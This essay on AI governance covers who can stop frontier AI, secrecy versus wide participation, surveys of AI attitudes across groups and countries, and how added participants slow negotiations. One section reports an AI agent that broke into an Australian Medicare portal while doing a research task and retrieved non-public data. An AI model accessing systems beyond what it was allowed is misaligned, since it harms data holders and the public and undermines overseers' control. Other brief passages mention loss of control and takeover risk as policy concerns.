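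No one has tested either argument on AI as capable as it assumes. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require a much broader check on power than preventing a coup. Courts and legislatures might also become less responsive to people, so the public would need some lasting power over them. Voting might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed responsive partly because people were useful to them, and AI could make people less useful. Many marginalised groups already have votes, or governments with seats at the UN, and still have little influence.

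### Who can stop a frontier system today?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that progress was too fast but that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responded by asking who has the power to stop them. The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for it if they fail to act.

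Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading AI company that had said who outside it could stop anything. Anthropic had promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and compared them to bank supervisors. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank does not pay its supervisor, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator who can only inspect and publish relies on the company to act on the findings.

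Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in their proposed remedy, which includes publicly naming whoever is responsible for each important decision. They also slightly overstate the problem if one counts governments. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company that refuses. But these powers give it no clear way to stop an American company from training a model or running one internally.

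Formal power can also fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. In November that year, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

### What Australia was not told

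People cannot object to a danger they have not heard about. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was running on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

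| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
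| 23 September | The prime minister tells the UN General Assembly |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A right to prompt notice could have shortened only the second delay. The first delay is in some ways more worrying, because the company had not yet identified what its own agent had done. The Australian government then took nine more days to tell its senior officials.

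Parliament did act as a check, though only afterwards. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before an inquiry in Sydney (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The timeline became public because a senator asked for the documents. Australia is rich and a close ally of the United States, so it is hardly marginalised. A poorer government with a smaller security team might have missed the email.

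### The case for a small circle

Some knowledge is dangerous to share. By 2011 two research teams had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That year, an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details in case someone used them to start a pandemic. The same problem arises with detailed results on how an AI model could help to make a weapon. Every extra reader adds some risk, and nobody can take the information back once it is shared.

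Cremer and Kemp doubt that nuclear secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But building a nuclear weapon takes a large industry, so secrecy may be more useful for weapons that a few people could make in an ordinary laboratory by following instructions.

Secrecy can also damage cooperation. One of the flu teams had used a virus from Indonesia, which had earlier stopped sharing samples because other countries were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Withholding the results would have given Indonesia another reason not to share. In 2012 the board reversed its advice, by 12 votes to 6 on the more disputed paper, and both papers were published.

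Letting more people act on their own judgement creates another danger, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic member of the group ends up deciding for everyone, and that person is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

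If each of n people has a chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful act is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses a 5% chance of error per person.

| Number of people | Harmful act happens if anyone can act alone | Harmful act happens if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 66% | Almost 0% |

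People who share information make similar mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller than calculated. Still, the calculation is a strong argument against giving many governments the weights of a dangerous model, since any one of them could release it. The same risk applies to Davidson and colleagues' plan to give several institutions access to the best systems, unless each can use a system without being able to copy it.

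The same calculation supports giving more people a vote on whether to release a model. Letting each member veto a release makes a harmful one less likely, but if members can also veto safety rules, any one of them can block a good rule. If each of 21 members has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block a good rule 66% of the time.

Broad groups may also neglect dangers that few people worry about. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. AI itself may be the best example, because in the early 2000s most of the people who worried about losing control of it came from the narrow circle that Cremer and Kemp criticise. A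 representative assembly would probably have spent nothing on the problem.

Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, for instance about climate change and nuclear power. That may be true once people take a danger seriously, but someone has to raise it first. Small groups therefore need the freedom and money to study dangers that few people take seriously yet, but not the power to impose their remedies on everyone else.

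The argument for secrecy has a similar limit. It justifies keeping a weapon recipe from the public but not from every outsider, since a court or a vetted panel could see it in private. It also did not require OpenAI to wait a month before warning the Australian agency, which needed to know about the weakness to fix it.

### Does the check have to come from marginalised people?

Famines suggest that independent institutions can protect people who have little power themselves. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of people starved in China, where local officials exaggerated the harvest and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Journalists and rival politicians there had their own reasons to expose a disaster,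 so villagers could be protected without taking part in decisions about food.

But chronic malnutrition has remained widespread in India, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that democracy does not prevent it. A famine is dramatic enough to threaten a government, while slow hunger among the poor is easier to ignore. Democracy could likewise be better at preventing sudden AI disasters than harms that build up over years.

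Independent institutions may also fail people whom the majority fears. In 1942 the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast and put them in camps. Congress passed a law to enforce the removal, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1944. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population and the economy depended on their work. The authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them. The local commander also opposed mass removal, so their economic importance was not the only reason, but the contrast with the West Coast fits Kulveit's claim that institutions treat people better when they need them.

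Voters may care even less about people abroad. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in an experiment reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, 2017), nearly 60% of American respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Iranians would have a much stronger reason to object, but they can't vote in American elections.

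A reckless attempt to train a very capable system would endanger judges and legislators along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to stop it if they know about it and have the power. They have less reason to act when the harm falls mainly on foreigners or an unpopular minority, so in those cases the people affected need some power of their own.

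## What do the people now left out want, and who speaks for them?

Many advocates of inclusion expect newcomers to be more careful with AI than the people who make the rules now. Older research on how Americans judge hazards partly supports this expectation, but surveys about AI match it poorly.

### The white male effect

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite Americans. They asked about 25 hazards, according to Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004). White men rated the risks lower than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women did. Nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings.

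Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who thought the risks were extremely low. Science News' *Risky Business* reports that these men also trusted experts more and disliked the idea of the public contributing to government decisions about risk.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues ran a new national survey for *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). White men again saw risk differently from other groups, but the difference was less clear than before, because Asian men saw certain risks much as white men did.

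Nonwhite men and women largely agreed, so biology can't explain these results. Flynn and his co-authors pointed instead to power, status, alienation and trust. Someone who helps run an industry, or trusts the people who do, has less reason to fear it. In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that some white men play down a danger when their social standing depends on the activity that causes it. If so, people whose careers depend on AI might underrate its risks, whatever their race or sex. That is plausible, but these studies covered hazards such as nuclear waste and street drugs, not AI.

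They also compared people's ratings with one another rather than with the harm that followed, so they can't show whether the white men were too relaxed or everyone else was too worried.

### Who worries about AI in the United States?

The most detailed recent figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults carried out in February. The table shows what people expected AI to do to society over the next 20 years, leaving out those who expected equal amounts of good and harm.

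| Group | Mostly positive (%) | Mostly negative (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22 | 36 | 12 |
| Women | 11 | 43 | 15 |
| White | 15 | 43 | 12 |
| Hispanic | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Black | 15 | 35 | 18 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 30 | 24 | 8 |
| Lower income | 14 | 40 | 19 |
| Middle income | 16 | 42 | 11 |
| Upper income | 23 | 33 | 8 |

Women are more worried than men, as in the older research, and more likely to think AI is advancing too fast (68% against 58%). But White adults are the most pessimistic racial group. The published figures don't separate White men from White women, so there could still be a group of White men who worry very little. Even so, adding Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans to a panel probably wouldn't make it more fearful of AI.

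The income gap widens if we count only people who gave an opinion. Of these, 49% of those with lower incomes expected mostly harm, compared with 36% of those with upper incomes. On the same basis, the gap between White and Black adults shrinks from eight percentage points to about six, which is only just outside the margin of error.

Familiarity with chatbots doesn't explain much either. Asian Americans use them the most and are the most hopeful. Adults under 30 also use them a lot, but they are the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting mostly harm.

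These differences are small compared with the worry Americans share. About two-thirds of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that AI was advancing too quickly, including most people in every racial group, and only 2% said too slowly. By June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2026) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

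A panel of randomly chosen Americans, whatever its racial make-up, would therefore probably start out wanting AI companies to slow down, but its members might not be thinking of catastrophe. About seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and someone who wants AI companies to slow down for that reason may have no view on how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

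### Are people in the Global South more optimistic?

The people now left out are on average more positive about AI, at least in the larger surveys. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous.

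Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports a similar divide. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more likely to think existing safeguards were adequate, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Young people seem hopeful too. In a survey across ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% of participants expected AI to improve their education (Stuff, 2026). The charity Restless Development ran the survey with academics from Makerere and Cambridge universities.

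But survey results depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus surveys in the United States. Interviews were face to face in countries such as India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, so the samples were not limited to people online. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports on a different question, whether members of Generation Z in 33 countries thought the dangers of AI "very serious". The next table shows both sets of results, using the Pew figures quoted in New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

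| Country | Adults more concerned than excited (%) | Generation Z calling the dangers "very serious" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 40 |
| Australia | 49 | 34 |
| Brazil | 48 | 23 |
| India | 19 | 40 |
| South Korea | 16 | 21 |

India is among the least worried countries by one measure and joint most worried by the other, while Brazil's ranking shifts almost as far in the opposite direction. Age may explain part of this. The questions also measure different things, because a person can be excited about AI and still think it very dangerous. Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness were now almost equally common worldwide and that many people felt both.

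People can be optimistic about AI and still worry about its risks. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the polling company Public First found in June 2026 that AI ranked above immigration and energy security as a concern across a group of countries that included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. *Will AI Take My Job* (2025) describes fear of losing jobs to AI as widespread in Latin America, though more common in some social groups than others.

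People in the Global South are, roughly and on average, more optimistic about AI, but there are large exceptions. This optimism is no reason to think that including them would by itself make AI rules stricter.

### Fear of misuse and fear of missed use

Debates about AI in rich countries tend to be about misuse, such as fraud, surveillance and weapons. Many poorer countries worry at least as much about "missed use", meaning the good AI could have done if people had been able to use it. A rule that delays a diagnostic tool by a year could lead to deaths in a district with one nurse, even if it does little harm in a city with plenty of doctors.

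At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, focused on the problem of developing countries missing out on AI. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the bloc and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary funding, technology transfer, and fair access to data and infrastructure. It said the talks should count as a success if more developing countries gained access to these things.

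The bloc also endorsed safe and secure AI, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination. It did not mention loss of control, biological weapons or any other catastrophe. The South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, opens its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) with the same phrase about development. It fears that those countries will come to depend on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data.

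Most of what the Group of 77 wants would have little effect on catastrophic risk. A farmer can get advice about crop disease from a model far too weak to help anyone make a weapon, and a country with trained regulators is better able to stop criminals from misusing AI. The group's call for "technology transfer" would conflict with reducing catastrophic risk if it meant sharing the weights of very capable models, or enough computing power to train them, but the group did not specify what it meant.

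Civil society groups from the same regions asked for something different. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published five demands for the Dialogue on 3 July 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The forum has 45 member organisations and the alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

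In CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the alliances wanted AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means holding back when an activity may do serious harm, even if the evidence is incomplete. They also called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights. Their examples were remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons.

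The alliances also wanted a global public computing facility, a "CERN for AI" with a central hub and a network of research centres open to people from developing countries. They were therefore stricter than the Group of 77 about how people use AI, but just as keen to spread the ability to build it. Whether the facility raised or lowered the risk would depend on who checked what researchers did there.

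Their July statement doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons. Four weeks later, both alliances joined three other coalitions in a read-out published by the Global Network Initiative. The list of possible bans now included AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Groups that care mainly about human rights were thus willing, at least in a wider coalition, to support a rule aimed at preventing catastrophe.

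### How some experts rank catastrophic risks

Publics and campaigners may not have thought much about catastrophe, so it would help to know what specialists in these regions think. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute project. They used surveys and interviews, with Latin America as the main case and the African Union as a comparison.

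Their general survey had only 17 respondents, including diplomats, technical experts, academics and company staff, and some were from other regions. Of these, 82% rated their worry about catastrophic AI risk at six or more out of ten. Respondents ranked military use as the most severe of seven risks and loss of control or malfunction as the least severe, although 59% still called the likely impact of the latter high or very high. When the researchers combined severity with probability, biological threats came last and loss of control second to last.

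These answers don't exactly match the categories that AI companies use. The survey grouped loss of control with malfunction, so one category covers both a chatbot that gives wrong answers and the much bigger problem of a system nobody can switch off. In interviews, several experts also used "loss of control" to mean that the public had lost control of AI to a few companies. Someone with that view may want strong limits on developers without believing that an AI system might rebel.

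Experts working in Latin America named critical infrastructure, organised crime and misinformation as urgent problems that cross borders. One interviewee thought people underrated biological risk, including the use of AI to design new illegal drugs.

With so few respondents, two or three different people could have changed the rankings. Ebner and colleagues also struggled to recruit women and to reach African experts, some of whom cancelled interviews at the last minute. We therefore can't generalise from their results to African or Latin American experts as a whole. The results do show that some people who work on these regions already take catastrophe seriously, and that the respondents ranked war above runaway AI.

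A fifth of the respondents said that confidence in governments' ability to manage the risks had lowered their worry, and everyone in that group was a diplomat. This matters for choosing delegates because governments usually send diplomats to treaty talks.

### Does attention to present harms push out catastrophe?

If people newly included in AI governance care most about jobs, surveillance and access, they might draw attention away from rarer but larger dangers. The best-known experiments on AI and attention tested the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

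In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

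This suggests that people can worry more about one kind of harm without worrying less about another. Talk of present harms is therefore less likely to make the public forget catastrophe, although the main finding is about whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The experiments also measured what people felt shortly after reading headlines. Officials may have to choose between topics even when they care about both, because a conference has a fixed number of hours and a safety institute has a fixed budget.

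The AI summits look at first like an example of crowding out. Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park focused on the dangers of frontier AI. By the 2025 summit in Paris, the agenda had widened to include jobs, public services and investment, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the meeting a missed opportunity.

But newcomers from poorer countries were not the main reason for the change. The French government, which hosted the meeting, wanted to attract AI investment, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Powerful countries can drop catastrophe from an agenda by themselves. Bristow and colleagues found that the policies often overlap, and where they do, a delegate who supports independent testing for the sake of fair treatment can also help catch a dangerous model.

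### Who speaks for whom?

A bloc's position can hide its members' views. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns point out that the Group of 77's July statement never mentions human rights, dignity or freedom. Yet Uruguay, which delivered that statement, explicitly supported AI grounded in human rights law when it spoke for itself. A bloc that includes both Uruguay and governments with little interest in human rights can agree on money and technology more easily than on limits to state power.

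The Group of 77 also asked for "full respect for national sovereignty" and for policy space, the freedom to choose one's own rules. A small country might use that freedom to resist pressure from a foreign technology company, but a government that tracks its critics with facial recognition could use the same freedom to resist the moratorium that the civil society alliances want. Adding such a government to the talks would make them more inclusive by the usual count of countries, but it could also make a rule against mass surveillance harder to get.

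Civil society groups can speak for people whom their governments surveil or neglect, but nobody elected them either. The two alliances wrote that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy, while Melbourne Business School found that people in emerging economies were comparatively satisfied with AI safeguards. The alliances may well know about harms that most people haven't met. But judging by the surveys, the Group of 77's hopeful tone seems closer to what the majority wants.

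In a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, and a later book, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò described a related problem within marginalised groups. People who reach an influential meeting have usually had more schooling, money or contacts than most of their group. When others in the room defer to them as the group's voice, those others may feel that they have dealt with exclusion while the people outside gain nothing. Táíwò took the term "elite capture" from development researchers, who used it when well-connected people took control of aid meant for everyone, and applied it to identity politics.

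This happens easily in AI governance. A delegate to a UN meeting in Geneva needs a visa, time off work, a plane ticket and fluency in diplomatic language. The Group of 77 (2026) asked in April for travel support for developing countries' representatives, and the coalitions behind the July read-out asked for help with visas. Such help would let more people attend, but a professional campaigner from Nairobi would still be much more likely to go than someone who labels data there. The two might agree about low pay but disagree about a rule that would send the work to another country.

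Táíwò doesn't conclude that such people should stay away. He wants groups to judge politics more by what it achieves than by who gets deference. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted the tap water was safe after the city changed its supply in 2014. Residents worked with outside scientists, whose tests found dangerous amounts of lead. Officials could not easily dismiss this evidence, and it brought the residents closer to the clean water they needed.

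### Participation for show

Even a well-chosen representative may have no effect. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which companies use participation to make a system look fair without changing it. They also pointed out that people already help build AI through work that often goes unpaid or unrecognised, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This work gives them no say in decisions about AI.

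*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) calls the same problem in international governance the "paradox of participation". Organisers can invite a proportional number of people from the Global South while the same countries and companies still control the money, agendas and decisions. Png thinks this has often happened. But she also argues that poorer countries are not passive, citing research on how they have blocked lopsided proposals and started international norms of their own.

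We therefore need ways to tell influence from attendance. Outsiders can check several signs:

- The final text contains a newcomer's proposal that was missing from the earlier draft.
- A powerful participant drops or weakens a proposal after newcomers object.
- Newcomers get a subject onto the agenda that the organisers had left out.
- The organisers give money, staff or a continuing vote to a body that newcomers help to run.
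- Decision-makers explain in writing why they rejected a proposal.

A written explanation is the weakest of these, because it shows only that somebody read the proposal. Changed text is better evidence, but a powerful country may have wanted the same words. The most convincing evidence is a change that a powerful participant resisted and then had to accept.

Small island states, some of which may disappear under rising seas, pressed for the 2015 Paris climate agreement to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Several large emitters resisted, and many governments had previously worked towards 2°C. The agreement commits countries to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands had less success on compensation. The agreement recognises the loss and damage that climate change causes, but the United States secured a statement that this gives no basis for liability.

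So the island states made the text more cautious. But emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Influence over a text reduces danger only if governments do what the text says.

The July read-out makes a similar check possible for AI. The five coalitions listed what they wanted in the summary that the Dialogue's co-chairs were to write, including a precautionary approach as the baseline for AI development and a list of uses that governments should ban or suspend. Anyone can compare these requests with the summary. But the summary binds nobody, so even a perfect match would show that the coalitions had influenced its wording but not yet that they had influenced any developer.

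### When newcomers would ask for more caution

The island states wanted a stricter limit because they would suffer most from warming and had little to gain from burning more coal. India, also a developing country, wanted room for its economy to grow. What countries stand to gain or lose also seems to explain their positions on AI better than the labels "North" and "South" do.

Countries now left out of AI governance disagree about autonomous weapons. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a binding treaty on them. Few of these countries expect to lead in making such weapons, but several have armed groups that might get hold of them. That December, 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against it. Adding Costa Rica to a small negotiation on military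 AI would probably make the rules stricter, while adding India might make them looser.

The table applies the same reasoning to other decisions about AI.

| Decision | People added | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ban autonomous weapons | Most Latin American governments | More caution |
| Whether police may use live facial recognition | Southern civil society alliances | More caution |
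| The same | Governments that already use it | Less caution |
| How widely to share computing power and models | Group of 77 governments | Less caution, unless someone monitors the access |
| How fast companies should develop AI | A random sample of Americans | More caution |
| When to stop training a model that may escape control | Group of 77 governments | Unknown |

The last row matters most for a sudden catastrophe. We can't tell from the Group of 77's statement or the opinion polls how most excluded countries would vote on stopping a training run. They have reason to be cautious, because they would share the danger and few of them own companies that would lose money. But some might trade their vote for access to the finished model. A negotiator who wants to include them to lower the risk would need to ask them about that specific choice and find out who in each country would have a say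 in the answer.

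## How much time does wider participation take?

It takes time to find out what excluded countries would accept and to persuade them. Researchers have measured such delays mostly in trade deals, EU laws and American regulations. Few of them looked at marginalised groups, so their results show how much adding participants in general slows decisions.

### Adding countries to a negotiation

Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the announcement of talks and the announcement of a deal. In their model, each doubling of the number of countries cuts the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal by about 36%. Drawing the countries from more than one region cuts that rate by about half.

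Their sample contains only agreements that governments signed. If talks among many countries are also more likely to collapse, adding countries hinders agreement more than the sample shows.

Moser and Rose also point to the global trade rounds. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round was unfinished after ten years. But the number of participants can't fully explain the difference, because the 1950–51 round took only seven months with 38 participants, while the 1960–62 round took 22 months with 26. Later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs.

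*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) found a much smaller effect in 198 trade negotiations since 1990. Each extra country made the talks about 2% longer, after controlling for differences such as how strictly the agreement would bind its members. The table shows how long talks would last under each model, compared with talks between two countries.

| Countries | Moser and Rose | Lechner and Wüthrich |
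|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 times as long | 1.04 times as long |
| 10 | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 4.4 times | 1.5 times |

The middle column assumes that talks are no more likely to finish in their third year than in their first. If they become more likely to finish over time, those multiples are too high. Most of the agreements had few members, so neither model is reliable for a treaty among 190 states.

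Negotiating time also depends on what an agreement covers and how long it is meant to last. Lechner and Wüthrich found that democracies usually finished faster than autocracies, but lost this advantage once an agreement required new commitments on about 19% of the provisions they examined. Almost everything in an AI treaty would be new, so even a small group of democracies might take a long time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones.

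Outside trade, in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) examined 168 agreements and included the number of parties among the possible causes of delay, but the result she highlights is about who made the first proposal. When an international organisation made it, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter. In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge ran a computer simulation of bargaining and found that more negotiators meant more delay, whereas how much they disagreed hardly mattered. That is hard to believe of real diplomats, and he offers it as a hypothesis for others to test.

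The only binding treaty on AI took about 25 months, from the first meeting of the Council of Europe's committee in April 2022 to when the organisation adopted the text in May 2024. That is slightly less time than the average trade deal took in Moser and Rose's sample, even though the negotiators included 46 member states, 11 other countries and the EU. They reached agreement partly by letting each country choose how to apply the treaty to private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI.

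### Consulting the public

Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that EU laws took longer to pass when the European Commission had consulted outsiders while preparing them. Consultation therefore seems to slow the later stages, even though it might reveal objections before lawmakers start to bargain. The study found no difference in how long laws took to pass between consultations open to anyone and those limited to invited groups. If that holds elsewhere, a government that already consults companies could let everyone else comment without adding much time.

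*In over their heads* (Chalmers, 2014), a study of more than 750 EU proposals from 2009 to 2013, also found that consultation slowed lawmaking. But the delay was smaller where officials had enough staff to process the submissions, so funding more staff can reduce it.

Consultation may not cause all of the delay, because officials have more reason to consult widely on contentious proposals, which would take longer anyway. But Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, describes how consultation could add to the conflict, because negative opinions from outside groups influence the positions of member states, which then need longer to agree.

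In the United States, an agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before issuing the final version. Many legal scholars believe that such procedures, together with demands from courts, Congress and the White House, have slowed rulemaking so much that it has "ossified". To test this, Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected four decades of rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, and compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when rulemaking is supposed to have ossified.

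| Year of proposal | Final within 200 days | Final within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | About 80% | About 90% |
| 1976–1990 | About 40% | About 65% |

Rules did take longer to complete, but the department also issued over 50% more of them per year and completed nearly 88% of its proposals, about the same share as before. Fewer than 1% of the final rules took five years or more.

We can't tell from the comparison how much of the delay came from the public. People could often comment in the earlier period too, but officials had much less to do in reply. In a final rule from 1959, the department said only that it had considered all relevant matters. By contrast, a 1986 rule about signs and structures in a Washington park came with almost 6,000 words summarising and answering comments. Replies like these make officials more accountable, but they take time to write.

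The slowest rules were often the scientifically difficult or contested ones. After 1974, the wildlife service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with virtually all of its other rules. Rules for frontier AI would probably resemble the endangered species rules.

Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that nothing in the study undermined the ossification thesis. The Yackees' other work mostly supports their position. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect faded or reversed as proposals got older. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies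 and concluded that fears about such procedures may be exaggerated, although agency leaders may overstate how fast their own agencies work. Even on the least favourable of these figures, from the Department of the Interior, the typical extra delay was months, and public comment caused only part of it.

### Why a veto takes longer than a voice

Unlike someone who comments on a rule, someone with a veto can stop it. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explained why adding vetoes favours the status quo. Each veto holder accepts only changes they prefer to the present policy, so a new policy has to fall within the range that all of them accept. Adding another veto can shrink that range but never widen it.

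Suppose countries are negotiating how strict an AI rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the present rule is at 2. Each country prefers rules closer to its own ideal. A country whose ideal is 5 will accept any rule from 2 to 8, because 2 and 8 are both 3 points from 5. The table shows what happens as four countries join one after another, each with a veto.

| Country | Its ideal | What it accepts | What all members accept |
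|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 to 2 | Only 2 |

Country B does not limit the group, C limits it to a small improvement, and D prevents any change. What newcomers want can therefore matter more than how many there are. Without new AI safety rules, developers usually carry on as before, so a veto over such rules tends to favour them.

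Vetoes can also cause delay even when an acceptable compromise exists. If everyone must agree, each country can hold out for a better deal because the others can't go ahead without it. Holding out is riskier under majority voting, since the others may form a majority without that country. Research on EU lawmaking has generally found that majority voting is faster than unanimity.

The evidence from trade on vetoes within countries is less consistent. In *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, Mölders found that negotiations tended to take longer when governments faced more political constraints. Lechner and Wüthrich found weak evidence of the reverse. Perhaps governments that face many vetoes at home avoid starting talks on anything they could not get approved.

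Consultation takes a more predictable amount of time when participants can't veto the decision, because organisers can set a closing date, read the comments and then decide. This time limit holds only if the decision is final. In the United States, people can sue when officials ignore their comments, and a court may give them something close to a veto.

### How AIDS activists sped up access to drugs

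Participation sometimes saves time. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took years to approve a new drug, longer than most people with AIDS could expect to live. Many of them were gay men, whom politicians and much of the public treated with contempt. On 11 October 1988, about a thousand protesters from ACT UP and allied groups surrounded the agency's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental treatments.

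Later that month, the FDA announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer trials. It had already been working on this change, which also fitted the administration's campaign against regulation, so the protesters don't deserve all the credit.

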